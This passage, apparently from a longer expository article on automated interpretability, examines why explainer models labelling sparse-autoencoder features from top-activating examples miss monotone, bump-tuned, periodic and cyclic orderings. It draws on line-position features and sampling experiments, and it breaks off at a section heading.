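# Whether language-model explainers can detect ordinal and cyclic structure in feature activations

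## Features, explainers and the kinds of order an activation can follow

Automated interpretability is the practice of using one language model to describe what the internal parts of another respond to. Researchers used to study these parts by hand, but they automated the work because a single model can have millions of them. Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing them, now offers search across 50 million. The descriptions tend to be very short, such as "cities" or "numbers and counts". A short label works well for a part that is on for one kind of text and off for everything else, but when the strength of the response depends on how large a number is, how far along a line the text is, or which day of the week it mentions, the label can name the right category and still leave out the order.

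### What a feature is

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, the model's internal state for a token is a vector, often of several thousand numbers, that depends on that token and the text before it. A feature is a function that takes a token in its context and returns one number, the activation. For example, a feature might have a high activation on "second" in "the second chapter" and an activation of zero on the same word in "a split second".

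Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, use a broader definition, under which a feature may return several numbers at once. Their toy example of the one-number case is a function that maps integer tokens to their integer values. The label "integers" correctly describes the inputs on which this function is active, but it leaves out the values, which contain all of the order.

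The obvious candidates for features are a model's own units, its neurons, but many neurons respond to several unrelated things. Most current work therefore takes its features from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that learns to rewrite the internal state as a sum of a few features drawn from a large dictionary. Han, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *SAGE*, write the encoder, the half that computes the activations, as

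$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_e\big)$$

where x is the internal state and f is the list of feature activations, a much longer list than x. The matrix W_e has one row of learned weights per feature, the two b terms are learned offsets, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. For a single feature this comes down to measuring how far the state reaches along one direction, adding a constant, and returning zero if the result is negative.

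The decoder then rebuilds the state by adding up one vector per active feature, called the feature's decoder direction, scaled by the feature's activation. Training minimises the squared error of the rebuilt state plus a penalty on the total activation, which pushes most features to zero on most tokens. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025) uses SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 9B with dictionaries of about 16,000 or 131,000 features, of which a few dozen are non-zero on an average token.

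An SAE activation is a graded quantity, so it can carry an order. But nothing in the training objective refers to order, and the features are numbered arbitrarily. Features 500 and 501 are no more likely to be related than any other pair, and the features for Monday and Tuesday could be numbered 500 and 90,000.

### From activations to a label

The standard way of labelling features comes from *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata et al., 2023). GPT-4 wrote an explanation for each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2, an older and much smaller model, and then scored the explanations. OpenAI, which published the work, reported that over 1,000 neurons had explanations scoring at least 0.8, but the vast majority scored poorly. The procedure was widely adopted anyway, and later pipelines mostly change what goes into the prompt.

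The two most important of those pipelines today are Delphi, an open-source library from the research group EleutherAI, and the one that runs on Neuronpedia. *Automating interpretability with agents* (Parkhamchuk and Payne) describes Delphi as the current standard for labelling SAE features.

In Paulo and colleagues' setup, Delphi first passes about 10 million tokens of web text through the model in stretches of 256 tokens and stores every non-zero activation. For each feature, it then picks 40 snippets of 32 tokens in which the feature is active, puts double angle brackets around the active tokens, and lists their activation strengths after the snippet. An explainer, in their case Llama 3.1 70B, reads the 40 snippets with instructions to summarise the common pattern briefly and not to list alternatives. It returns about a sentence, which a language model then scores on texts the explainer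 did not see.

The prompt also contains worked examples. The snippets in one of them include "over the moon", with activation strengths of 5, 6 and 9 on the three words. In the version of the prompt that spells out intermediate reasoning, the sample answer states that activation is highest for the more common idioms, but its final label, "Common idioms in text conveying positive sentiment", omits this gradation.

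Pipelines differ in which texts they pick and how they display them. According to EleutherAI, Bills and colleagues listed every token on its own line with its activation beside it. The classic choice of texts is the top-activating examples, the snippets in the corpus on which the feature is most active. Delphi can use these or sample from weaker activations as well. Neuronpedia uses an explainer called *np_max-act-logits*, which takes 24 tokens around the highest activation, the top token itself, and the ten output tokens that the feature promotes most. Lin (2025), in *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method*, explains that its answers are deliberately brief, partly to fit into crowded diagrams. For one feature, the older method answered "citation numbers" and the new one answered "say 8", because the token right after the strongest activation was always an 8. The new answer is an improvement,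 but the format leaves little room for more than a category or a token.

Parkhamchuk and Payne checked Delphi's labels by hand for 50 features of a small Gemma model and judged 19 of the labels unsatisfactory. Some were too broad or too narrow, and a couple were wrong. One label, for a feature that responds to times and dates in event announcements, spent 89 words listing individual weekday markers and time ranges. Fifty features from one layer is a small sample, but it suggests that a label from a standard pipeline is best treated as a first guess.

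### Three scores

In detection, a scoring model receives the explanation and a shuffled batch of texts, and predicts for each whole text whether the feature is active in it. The score reflects how often these predictions are correct.

Fuzzing gives a scorer texts with some tokens marked, and the scorer classifies each text by whether the marked tokens fit the explanation. The marks are on tokens where the feature is active in some texts and on randomly chosen tokens in others.

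In simulation, the scorer uses only the explanation to predict how strongly the feature activates on each token. The score is the Pearson correlation between the predicted and true activations.

Of the three methods, only simulation requires the scorer to predict how strongly a feature activates, and it is by far the most expensive. Paulo and colleagues estimate that scoring 100,000 features with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model costs about $590 by detection, $680 by fuzzing, and $3,600 to $18,700 by simulation, depending on the variant. Unsurprisingly, the example run in Delphi's documentation, *Automated Interpretability*, uses detection.

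In their tests, random explanations had a median score of 0.51 on both detection and fuzzing, about what guessing would give, while explanations from the pipeline had medians of 0.74 and 0.76. When they left the activation strengths out of the explainer's prompt, the medians fell by 0.01. Explainers may make little use of the strengths, or they may use them in ways that yes-or-no scores do not measure. The experiment cannot distinguish these possibilities, because a scorer would give much the same yes-or-no answers whether the label was "numbers" or "numbers, more strongly the larger they are".

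### Tuning curves

To see order in an activation, one has to plot it against something ordered. The usual tool is the tuning curve, a term from neuroscience. Take a variable V, such as the size of a number or the position of a token in its line. For every value v, average the activation of feature j over all the tokens at which V has that value:

$$\tau_j(v) = \mathbb{E}\,[\,f_j \mid V = v\,]$$

Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) used such curves in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* to identify features of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku that track the number of characters since the last line break.

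A tuning curve depends on the choice of V. The same feature can be flat against one variable and sharply tuned to another, so a flat curve rules out only the order tested. The average can also mislead, because it rises whether the feature activates more strongly at higher values or equally strongly on a larger share of the tokens there.

Ordinary text can also provide too few activations to show an order that a feature really follows. In the larger of the two Gemma dictionaries, Paulo and colleagues found that on average 30% of the features in a layer activated no more than 200 times over the 10 million tokens. If one of these features responded to numbers, and its 200 activations were spread evenly over the numbers from 1 to 100, each point on its tuning curve would be based on two active tokens.

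### Four patterns

In the simplest ordered pattern, a monotone one, the activation only rises or only falls along the ordering. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, gave 17 models the sentence "The number is n" for every n from 1 to 40 and recorded individual neurons at the number. In every model, the best neuron's activation correlated with the size of the number, with correlations between 0.68 and 0.98 on numbers not used to select it. These are neurons, not SAE features, but both give one value per token, so the idea carries over. A full description of such a neuron would be something like "numbers, with activation growing with their size".

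A bump-tuned feature peaks at one place in the ordering and falls off on both sides, like the Claude 3.5 Haiku feature that is active roughly 35 to 55 characters into a line. Bumps are easy to miss. When Wu and colleagues ranked neurons by their linear correlation with the number, they found only monotone ones, because a curve that rises and then falls has a weak linear correlation with a steadily rising quantity. When they used a rule that allowed for a peak in the middle, they found bell-shaped neurons in all 17 models, though far fewer among the best-tuned neurons of the Qwen family than in Llama, Phi or Mistral. An explainer or a person who looks only for "more" and "less" can miss bumps in the same way.

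The form of the SAE encoder suggests why bumps should turn up among SAE features too. If the internal states for successive values lay along a straight line, the activation measured along any one direction could only rise or only fall. If they lie along a curve, the states that reach furthest in a given direction can be a stretch in the middle, and the ReLU sets the rest to zero.

An activation can also repeat at a fixed interval. A feature with a period of ten might be active on 7, 17, 27 and 37 and silent on the numbers between them, so it tracks the last digit. Engels and colleagues cite earlier work by Gould and others that found features with this period. Other evidence suggests that models represent numbers partly in this form. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) describes how the vectors that pretrained models assign to number tokens break into Fourier components, which are waves of fixed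 period along the number line. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) reports that probes, which are simple linear readouts, recovered waves with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 20 from the internal states of a Llama model doing addition. A probe shows that the information lies along some direction in the state, but an SAE may not have a feature pointing that way, so these results don't establish how common periodic SAE features are.

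A period-ten feature peaks at every tenth number, so its correlation with size is close to zero. Its top-activating examples would be a mix of small and large numbers that share a final digit. An explainer could identify the digit, but the explanation "numbers" would also fit every example.

The last pattern is a cycle that several features form together. An SAE might have one feature for each day of the week, active only on that day. "Tuesday" would then be a correct and complete label for the Tuesday feature. The cycle appears only when the features are compared, because the states they reconstruct lie around a circle in calendar order, with Sunday next to Monday. Engels and colleagues found such a ring by grouping SAE features with similar decoder directions. "Ring" here describes only how the seven days are arranged, and the points between them may have no meaning. In *Spokes, not a Ring*,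 Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) found that the model they studied most closely behaves more as if it had seven separate states.

Monotone, bump-tuned and periodic activation are properties of a single feature, whereas a ring is a property of a group of features. A feature's tuning curve shows the single-feature patterns if it is plotted against the right variable, and an explainer with the right evidence about that feature could in principle report them.

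Order within a feature and order across features are not always separate. Several bump-tuned features can each cover part of one ordering, which *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) calls "tiling", and then there is an order within each feature and another across the family. Periodic structure can also be of either kind. A single wave of period ten is a pattern in one direction of the state, but a sine and a cosine of that period together place the ten last digits around a circle. Labelling an order depends on whether the evidence about a single feature contains it. The evidence about the Tuesday feature does not, so a pipeline that takes features one at a time could label all seven days correctly without detecting the cyclic order of the week.

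## Why top-activating examples hide order

A monotone, bump-tuned or periodic pattern is present in a single feature's activations, unlike the order of the week. An explainer can still miss the pattern because pipelines often give the explainer only the texts that activate the feature most. Three invented features, simple enough to work out by hand, illustrate how much this selection removes.

### A feature that rises with a number

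Let the first feature respond to whole numbers from 1 to 100, with activation

$$a(n) = \frac{n}{100}$$

so that 20 gives 0.20 and 100 gives 1.00. Suppose that a corpus contains each number 1,000 times and that a pipeline picks the 40 strongest examples. All 40 will be occurrences of 100. A sensible explainer would answer "the number 100", or perhaps "percentages" if many of the snippets happened to come from texts about them.

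A real feature's activation for the same number also varies with context, which lets other numbers into the top 40. If context adds random variation with a standard deviation of 0.05, the top 40 will typically contain about seventeen 100s, ten 99s, six 98s and a handful of smaller numbers, with one or two below 96. The likely label is now "large numbers", which is better, but examples running from 95 to 100 don't show whether 60 activates the feature more than 30 does.

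The activation strengths add very little information about order. On average, this feature's activation is 0.04 higher on 100 than on 96. Among the top 40 examples, the average difference is only about 0.004, because a 96 is selected only when its context makes its activation unusually high. Selecting examples by activation therefore removes nine tenths of the slope the explainer needs to detect the order. If the prompt also rounds the strengths to whole numbers, like the 5, 6 and 9 in Delphi's worked example, the remaining slope is lost too.

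### A feature that peaks in the middle of a line

The second feature depends on where a token stands in its line. If c is the number of characters since the last line break, let

$$a(c) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{(c-62)^2}{200}\right)$$

The activation is 1.00 at character 62, 0.61 at characters 52 and 72, 0.14 at characters 42 and 82, and nearly zero at the start of the line.

Every top example is now a token at or near character 62 of its line. The token could be anything, such as "of", "called" or the second half of a surname. The examples share their distance from the previous line break, which a short snippet may not include. Tokens average about 4.5 characters, according to Gurnee and colleagues. If Neuronpedia's 24-token window has the strongest token in the middle, it reaches back about 54 characters, to around the eighth character of the line. An explainer would get prose fragments with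 nothing obvious in common, and would probably name a topic or type of word that several of them happened to share.

Longer snippets would include the line break, but the explainer would then have to count the characters between the break and the marked token in each one. That is awkward for a model that receives text as tokens, and "text with line breaks" is a much easier pattern to detect. The selection of examples is also misleading, because only lines of at least about 62 characters can supply a top example, so "long lines" would describe them all.

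If the explainer counted correctly, it would get roughly 62 every time and could report that position. It still could not report how far the response extends on either side, because a feature active only at character 62 and one active from 40 to 84 would have much the same top examples.

### A feature that repeats every ten numbers

For the third feature, let

$$a(n) = \max\!\left(0, \cos\frac{2\pi n}{10}\right)$$

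The activation falls from 1.00 at 10 to 0.81 at 11, 0.31 at 12 and zero at 13. It stays at zero through 17, then rises to 0.31 at 18, 0.81 at 19 and 1.00 at 20. The top examples are 10, 20, 30 and so on, so the obvious label is "round numbers".

This label fits every example but covers only a small part of the feature's activity. The feature is active on numbers that end in 8, 9, 0, 1 or 2, which is half of all numbers, and only a fifth of those are round. Even weighted by activation strength, round numbers account for only 31% of the total.

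An explainer that sees only the top-activating examples could still identify the period and answer "multiples of ten". But it could not tell that the activation is lower at 9 and 11, lower still at 8 and 12, and falls off in the same way on both sides of every multiple, because the examples leave out the numbers between the multiples. Without those numbers, it cannot distinguish a wave from a detector of final zeros.

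### What choosing by maximum removes

To infer an order, an explainer has to see the activation change as some variable changes. Top-activating examples include only inputs whose activation is above a high threshold, so the activation hardly varies, and the variable takes only values near the peaks of the tuning curve. These values lie at one end of the ordering for a monotone feature, in one stretch in the middle for a bump-tuned feature, and near one point in each period for a periodic feature.

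Features that agree at their peaks therefore become impossible to tell apart, however much they differ elsewhere. The table gives the activations of four invented features at five numbers. The first is the rising feature from above, the second is its fourth power, the third is a bump centred on 100, and the last is active only on 100.

| Number | Rises evenly | Rises steeply | Bump at 100 | Only 100 |
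|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 50 | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 75 | 0.75 | 0.32 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| 95 | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.00 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

In a corpus that contains each number 1,000 times, all four features have the same evidence, 40 snippets containing the number 100 with an activation of 1.00. No explainer could give each feature its own correct label from these snippets.

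A larger corpus makes the problem worse. If each number occurred once, the top 40 examples of the evenly rising feature would run from 61 to 100, and an explainer might detect the trend. With 1,000 occurrences of each, the list would need more than 50,000 examples to reach 50. The practical remedy is to choose the examples differently, for instance by sampling across the whole range of activations.

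People have good reason to look at the strongest examples, though. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that a feature's maximum activations commonly have a clear focus, while its lower ones are noisier. The top examples of one feature relate to nuclear weapons, but at lower strengths it also activates on "troops" in a sentence about Afghanistan and Iraq. Another feature, apparently for the Space Shuttle, activates on "shuttle" in a text unrelated to space and on "enterprise" where the word refers to the aircraft carrier. Leaving out these cases helps someone who wants to name a category.

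Weak activations can be either noise or signal. The periodic feature's activation of 0.31 on 12 is as much a part of its pattern as its activation of 1.00 on 10, but a rule that discards weak activations removes the 0.31 along with the stray shuttles.

### Line breaks in Claude 3.5 Haiku

The best documented real case is line breaking, which Gurnee and colleagues studied in a paper published in October 2025. Emails, source code and court rulings often have a fixed line width, and a model that continues such a text has to predict where each line ends. In one of their prompts, lines can be up to 50 characters long, the current line has reached 42, and the natural next word is "aluminum". With its space and full stop, the word takes up ten characters, so the model should break the line first. To do this, it needs the length of the current line, the usual length of lines in the text and the length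 of the next word, none of which is stated in the tokens.

The researchers first looked for these quantities with probes and made little progress, partly because they did not yet know what to look for. They did better with a dictionary of ten million features from a crosscoder, a variant of the SAE that covers several layers at once. Dozens of these features were vaguely related to newlines and line-broken text. The researchers write that the differences between them were not obvious from flipping through the activating examples, and that their roles became clear only after tests on synthetic text. Since experienced researchers were reading the examples themselves, the difficulty probably came more from the examples than from the readers' skill.

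The synthetic text is a varied collection of prose with its original newlines removed and new ones inserted at a fixed width, always at a word boundary. There are 28 versions, one for every width from 15 to 150 characters in steps of five. Every feature's tuning curve was computed against the number of characters from the last newline to the end of each token.

In text with a single line width, the characters already used and the characters left on a line always add up to about the same number, so a feature that tracks one will seem to track the other as well. Using 28 widths makes it possible to distinguish the two, because character 40 is near the end of some lines and far from the end of others.

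Ten features had smooth curves that varied strongly with the character count. Two of them had already appeared in the aluminum prompt, where one seemed to be active from about 35 to 55 characters and the other from about 45 to 65. The ranges overlap, so two features are active at most positions, and they widen along the line. The researchers compare this widening to the way animals perceive numbers. A complete label for one of these features would have to give both its peak position and the width of its range. Readers can find the peak from top-activating examples only by counting characters, and they cannot find the width from those examples at all.

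#### The curve behind the ten features

The researchers also examined the model's internal states directly. They averaged the states after the second layer for each of the 150 character counts and applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most. Six directions captured 95% of the variance. In this six-dimensional subspace, the 150 averages form a twisting curve that looks like a helix in the first three directions. When the researchers rebuilt the states from the ten features alone, they got nearly the same curve, with slight kinks near the features' decoder directions.

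There are ten bumps, rather than one feature that rises from the start of the line to the end, because this curve bends. A linear probe on the states after the first layer predicted the character count with an R² of 0.985, where 1 would be a perfect fit, but Gurnee and colleagues point out that a good linear fit does not mean that the model represents the count along a single straight line. Someone who saw only the R² might wrongly expect a single feature with steadily growing activation, and look for an explanation such as "later in the line".

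Two interventions confirmed that the model uses this information. Erasing the subspace substantially worsened the model's predictions only where the next token was a newline. In the aluminum prompt, the researchers replaced the part of the state that represented 42 characters with the average for other counts, which changed whether the model broke the line. The order hidden in the examples is therefore central to what these features do, and an analyst who dismissed them as "something about newlines" would miss the mechanism.

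#### Features that are all active on the same token

Position in a line varies from one word to the next, but some of the other features that Gurnee and colleagues found are active on only one kind of token, which makes their examples look even more alike. One family is active on newlines and tracks the width of the line that just ended. Another tracks how many characters of space were left when a line broke early. This helps predict the next word, because a word shorter than that space would have fitted on the previous line.

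The researchers warn against dismissing the features in the second family as "newline" features. The label is narrowly correct, since every top example peaks on a newline, but it applies equally to every feature in both families, so it can't be used to tell them apart.

The same thing happens in tables written in Markdown, a simple text format that separates cells with vertical bars. The researchers found features that are active on these bars in particular rows or columns. They saw the pattern by plotting the features' activations by location in 20 synthetic tables. In a list of top examples, each feature would look like a collection of vertical bars, and a reader would have to count rows or columns to notice the pattern.

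Some features depend on two variables. Three of the character-count features described in an appendix to the paper are active over the same range, roughly 20 to 45 characters into the line. The first is active whatever the line width, the second is more active in text with long lines, and the third is more active close to the end of the line. Features deeper in the model combine the space left on the line with the length of the next word, and are active only when the word would not fit. For features like these, even a correct position label would be incomplete, and an explainer would need examples that vary both variables independently.

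The examples did point the researchers towards newlines and line-broken text, and so towards the variable worth testing. Gurnee and colleagues were studying the model, not explainers. They did not report how an automated pipeline would have labelled the ten features, and they gave the number of confusing ones only as "dozens".

### The same kind of feature in open models

Sinii and Balagansky (2026) come closer to testing the labels themselves in *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, a replication on open-weight models. The Llama and Gemma models they used have public SAEs, and Neuronpedia publishes automatic labels for features of this kind, so it was possible to compare a feature's tuning curve with its label.

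They took 1,000 web documents that contained no newlines, wrapped them into lines of 150 characters and recorded how far each token was from the last break. For each model they chose the layer where a linear probe predicted position best, which was layer 5 in Llama 3.1 8B and layer 11 in Gemma 2 9B. They then computed each SAE feature's tuning curve, τ_j for feature j, over the positions c in the line, and ranked the features by the variance of this curve:

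$$s_j = \mathrm{Var}_c\,\big[\tau_j(c)\big]$$

The variance is high for any curve that is far from flat, so it also picks up features that peak mid-line, which a correlation with position can miss. However, it favours features with large activations, since doubling a feature's activation quadruples its variance, and a weak but sharply tuned feature could rank low.

In Llama, the fourth-ranked feature, 126269, peaks near character 62. In Gemma, the fifth-ranked feature peaks near character 69. Among the top 20 features of each model, the peaks are spread over almost the whole line, from character 0 to 149. In GPT-2, the curves were less clean and the peaks tended to be near the ends of the line. This fits with the GPT-2 models' poor performance on the task. They predicted between 12% and 20% of the newlines correctly, compared with 78% for Gemma 2 9B.

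Sinii and Balagansky compared the curves with the automatic labels and found that the labels often sounded plausible but missed the features' role in tracking position. This is the most direct evidence so far that published labels omit this kind of order. However, the comparison was qualitative, and they did not score the labels or count how many failed, so the study shows that the problem occurs in two widely used sets of SAEs but not how common it is.

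This result is unsurprising given how such labels are made. Neuronpedia labels another feature of the same Llama SAE, number 126579, "names referenced in the text". GPT-4o mini, a small and now old model, wrote that label from pairs of tokens and activations. The examples on the feature's page come from 24,576 stretches of web text, each 128 tokens long. Many web pages put each paragraph on a single long line, so line breaks there usually mark the end of a paragraph. A feature that tracks position in wrapped text would have few suitable examples in such text, and a list of tokens and activations would not draw attention to the number of characters since the last break.

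Every line in the replication is 150 characters wide, so a token at character 62 is always about 88 characters from the end. The Llama feature that peaks near character 62 could therefore track either distance from the start of the line or distance to its end, an ambiguity the original study avoided. The label "about 62 characters into a line" would be better than the published ones, but it might still name the wrong variable. Rerunning the test with 100-character lines would distinguish the two, because the peak would stay near character 62 if the feature tracks distance from the start and move to around character 12 if it tracks distance to the end.

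Features with bumps along an ordering also occur outside line breaks. A 2024 research note, *Understanding Positional Features in Layer 0 SAEs*, describes about 50 of them among the 24,576 features of an SAE for the smallest GPT-2 model, where they track a token's position in the whole text. GPT-2 adds a learned vector for each position to the vector for each token, and at the start of the network this sum is the entire internal state. The researchers could therefore compute the activation for every combination of token and position, then average over all the tokens to isolate the effect of position. Most of the position features cover a range of neighbouring positions. In a list of their top examples, the active tokens would be a random assortment.

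Years and weekdays behave similarly. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) plots the ten most relevant features of several SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B against the year, and finds that each responds to a limited part of the range. An explainer would probably do better on these than on character-count features, because years appear in the text. Given examples that all mention years in the 1920s, it could easily answer "the 1920s", but the examples would not show whether the activation falls off gradually through the 1930s or stops at 1929.

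### Periodic features with misleading examples

The top examples for the invented periodic feature were at least numbers, but Goodfire, an interpretability company, found real features in GPT-2 whose top examples don't suggest numbers at all. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* uses features from a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE that learns to reproduce the outputs of the model's feed-forward layers. The researchers ran GPT-2 on about 100 versions of the sentence "The war lasted from the year 17YY to 17", each with a different two-digit year in place of YY, and measured how strongly each feature promoted every possible two-digit completion.

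One feature promotes even numbers and suppresses odd ones when the year in the prompt is odd, a pattern with a period of two. Its top-activating examples are words that come just before the second half of a contrasting pair, such as "and" in "pros and cons" or "or" in "right or wrong", and have nothing to do with parity. Given only these examples, an explainer would probably label the feature "conjunctions between opposites". Goodfire suggests that the feature represents opposition in general, with odd and even as one case, an attractive reading that rests on a single feature.

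A second feature promotes numbers that end in 5 or 0 and suppresses those that end in 4, 6, 9 or 1. Its top examples are mostly punctuation marks near a 5. The label "punctuation near the number 5" would hint at the pattern but leave out the interval of five.

Unlike the invented cases, these show that choosing examples by maximum activation can remove a whole domain, not only the gradation within it. If a feature is most active on contrasting phrases and only moderately active on years, years will never appear among the top examples, however regular the feature's response to them. Taking more snippets from the top of the range would add more contrasting phrases.

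Goodfire measured the features' effects on the output, so the evidence is less direct than it looks. The score for each pair of years is the feature's activation on the prompt multiplied by a fixed effect on the completion. A pattern across completions, such as the preference for multiples of five, therefore shows what the feature promotes rather than how its activation varies with the year. Its activation is reflected only in patterns across prompts. A third feature comes closest to having periodic activation, because for some inputs it is active mainly on years ending in 1, and it promotes numbers ending in 2. Its top examples are tokens that precede a 2 in lists, dates and legal documents, so an explainer could correctly describe what the feature promotes and still miss the last digit of the input.

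The two kinds of evidence also disagreed in the other direction. The top examples of the most influential feature suggested that it picks out later years in a passage full of dates. In the test sentence, it mostly promoted completions above 60, largely regardless of the year in the prompt. Another feature had an effect in the test sentence only when the year was 1711, although its top examples preceded all sorts of numbers below 30. Goodfire's researchers say the reason for these discrepancies is unclear. One possibility they raise is that their measure takes each feature in isolation, while the examples come from the full model. A test with one sentence shows only how the feature behaves in that sentence, which may be as unrepresentative as the top examples.

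### When people check the labels

Human review might catch what the explainer misses. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents a system in which researchers inspect SAE features and sort the failures of automatic labelling by cause. The system shows them each feature's activating examples, along with explanations from three explainers and scores from three metrics. It extends their judgements from a small sample to the rest of the dictionary. The paper demonstrates the system on 16,384 features with three domain experts.

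Every feature falls into one of five categories, none of which is for explanations that miss an ordering. The first category is for features that are well explained. The next two are for features whose explanations missed a pattern of syntax, such as a shared word ending, or a pattern of context, such as a topic or tone. The last two are for faults of the SAE, either noisy activation, where the examples have no coherent pattern, or incoherent splitting, where two features divide a single concept without a clear boundary.

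An expert who noticed that a feature follows the position in a line could perhaps classify it as missed context, but is unlikely to notice because the procedure starts from the activating examples. Kim and colleagues define a well-explained feature as one whose explanations capture the pattern its activating examples share. If those examples are the strongest ones, "round numbers" meets this definition for the invented periodic feature. Comparing the three explainers would not reveal the error either, since all three would have seen the same round numbers. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that explainers can agree because they share a bias, so the system uses metrics as a second check. Whether a metric would catch a missing order depends on which texts it tests and whether it accounts for activation strength.

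Ordered features could also be mistaken for faults in the SAE. A feature that peaks at character 62 might look like noisy activation because the words at that position share no theme. Judged by their examples, two neighbouring features from the newline family would look much like incoherent splitting, because both would seem to be about line-broken text and neither would have an obvious boundary. Kim and colleagues recommend filtering out noisy features and retraining the SAE when it splits concepts badly. Following that advice for features like the ten in Claude 3.5 Haiku would mean discarding or trying to merge the parts of the dictionary that track position most precisely.

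## Widening the evidence: weaker activations, output tokens and activation vectors

The easiest way to help an explainer detect order is to change its input. The input can include activations below the top of the range, texts that don't activate the feature, the tokens the feature promotes in the output, and the feature's vector. Most of this material already exists.

### Sampling weaker activations

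Delphi can pick examples from anywhere in the range of activations. Random sampling draws from all the texts that activate the feature. Quantile sampling sorts those texts by activation, splits the list into equal parts, often ten, and takes the same number from each part. The two methods give similar prompts, because a random draw of 40 texts contains four from each tenth on average.

In 2024, Paulo and colleagues compared both methods with top-activating examples, using more than 500 features as their testbed. Each label faced 100 texts that activate the feature, ten from each tenth of the sorted list, and 100 texts that don't. Besides detection and fuzzing, the researchers used an embedding score, which measures how well a small text-retrieval model finds the activating texts when the label is its search query. The median scores were:

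| Examples shown | Fuzzing | Detection | Embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| By quantile | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| Top only | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.70 |

Wider sampling raised the fuzzing score by 0.03 or 0.04 and the detection score by 0.02, but lowered the embedding score. Showing more examples also made little difference. The median fuzzing score was 0.73 with ten examples, 0.76 with 40 and 0.75 with 60.

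The labels changed more than the medians suggest. Those from top examples were narrower, so they ruled out non-activating texts more reliably but missed more of the weakly activating ones. For one feature, the top examples led to a label about buffers that separate or protect things. The wider sample added "buff", "buffs" and "Buffy", and the detection score rose from 0.74 to 0.93. For another feature, the score fell. Its top examples were about food, often leftovers, and their label scored 0.89, but the wider sample produced a vague label about words near prepositions and articles, which scored 0.54. None of the three scores measures whether a label described a gradation.

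Differences of this size are also hard to interpret for a single feature. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) studied SAEs on Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, varying the corpus, the random draw of activating examples, the explainer and the wording of the explanation one at a time. For simulation scores on Pythia, the draw of examples accounted for 59% of the variance, while the type of SAE accounted for less than 7%.

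They also calculated how much of the variance in scores came from lasting differences between features. This measure is 1 if each feature's score is the same every time and about 0 if a feature's scores are no more alike than the scores of different features. Across repeated draws on Pythia, it was about 0 for simulation, 0.18 for detection and 0.35 for fuzzing, and all three were lower on Apertus. The explanations stayed similar even when the scores changed a lot, which suggests that much of the noise comes from the scoring.

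Averages over many features were steadier, so the medians from 500 features are more reliable than any one feature's score. If relabeling a single feature from a wider sample raises its score from 0.75 to 0.80, that means very little unless the sampling is repeated. Van der Ben and colleagues did not compare top-only with quantile sampling, so their results show how noisy the comparison is but not which method is better.

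### Why quantiles help some ordered features and not others

Wider sampling should work well for the invented feature that rises with a number. Its 40 examples would now run from small numbers with weak activations to large numbers with strong ones, so a good explainer could notice the trend. Wider sampling would also help with the periodic feature, because a quantile sample would contain equal shares of numbers ending in 8, 9, 0, 1 and 2, each shown with its activation strength. An explainer that compared last digits could then find both the period and how the activation falls off.

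The feature that peaks at character 62 of a line is harder. Suppose that activations below 0.1 count as zero, which leaves it active from character 41 to character 83, and that tokens are spread evenly over these positions. Sorting them by activation and cutting the list into rough fifths gives:

| Part of the sample | Activation | Characters since the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest fifth | 0.92–1.00 | 58–66 |
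| Second fifth | 0.73–0.88 | 54–57 and 67–70 |
| Third fifth | 0.49–0.67 | 50–53 and 71–74 |
| Fourth fifth | 0.24–0.43 | 45–49 and 75–79 |
| Weakest fifth | 0.11–0.20 | 41–44 and 80–83 |

Each activation quintile mixes tokens from both sides of the peak, and the average position in each is 62. Across the sample, the correlation between activation and position is zero. An explainer comparing strong and weak examples would have to detect that the weak ones are more spread out in position, which it can only determine by counting characters. Quantiles sort examples by activation, which matches the order of the underlying variable only if the feature is monotone.

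The pattern is easier to see if each example includes the variable's value. Sorted by activation, seven tokens from the table are at characters 62, 55, 70, 49, 76, 43 and 82, which seem to jump back and forth. Sorted by position, their activations are 0.16, 0.43, 0.78, 1.00, 0.73, 0.38 and 0.14, which makes the bump, its peak and its approximate width obvious. Adding a few tokens where the feature is inactive, such as at character 20 or 100, would show where the response stops. The pipeline already has the texts and activations this requires.

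However, someone has to choose the variable. A script could attach several at once, such as the characters since the last line break, the position in the document and the last digit of any number, but each one added makes a coincidental correlation more likely. With 40 examples and 20 variables unrelated to the feature, the strongest of the 20 correlations would typically be around 0.34, so any pattern found this way needs checking on fresh examples. Paulo and colleagues varied the number, length and source of their examples, but did not try adding such values.

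### Near misses

Silent examples are more useful if they closely resemble the active ones. Paulo and colleagues point out that most features are active in less than 0.1% of the text, so a random silent text is unlikely to contain even the right kind of token. If the active examples mention 90 passengers and the silent ones are about gardening, the label "numbers" is enough to explain the difference. A silent example with 40 passengers would rule out that label and draw attention to the value.

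Paulo and colleagues suggest finding such near misses by using features with similar decoder directions. Texts that activate one feature but not its neighbour could then serve as counterexamples for the neighbour. They did not measure whether this improves labels.

Using near misses from neighbouring features could suit ordered features particularly well. The neighbours of a line-position feature are likely to be other line-position features, so its near misses would be tokens at character 30 or 95 of a line in similar prose. These would count against the explanation "text with line breaks", which fits the neighbours equally well. The explainer would still need the character counts to find the right answer, and the pipeline would have to discard tokens where both the feature and its neighbour are active.

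### The tokens a feature promotes

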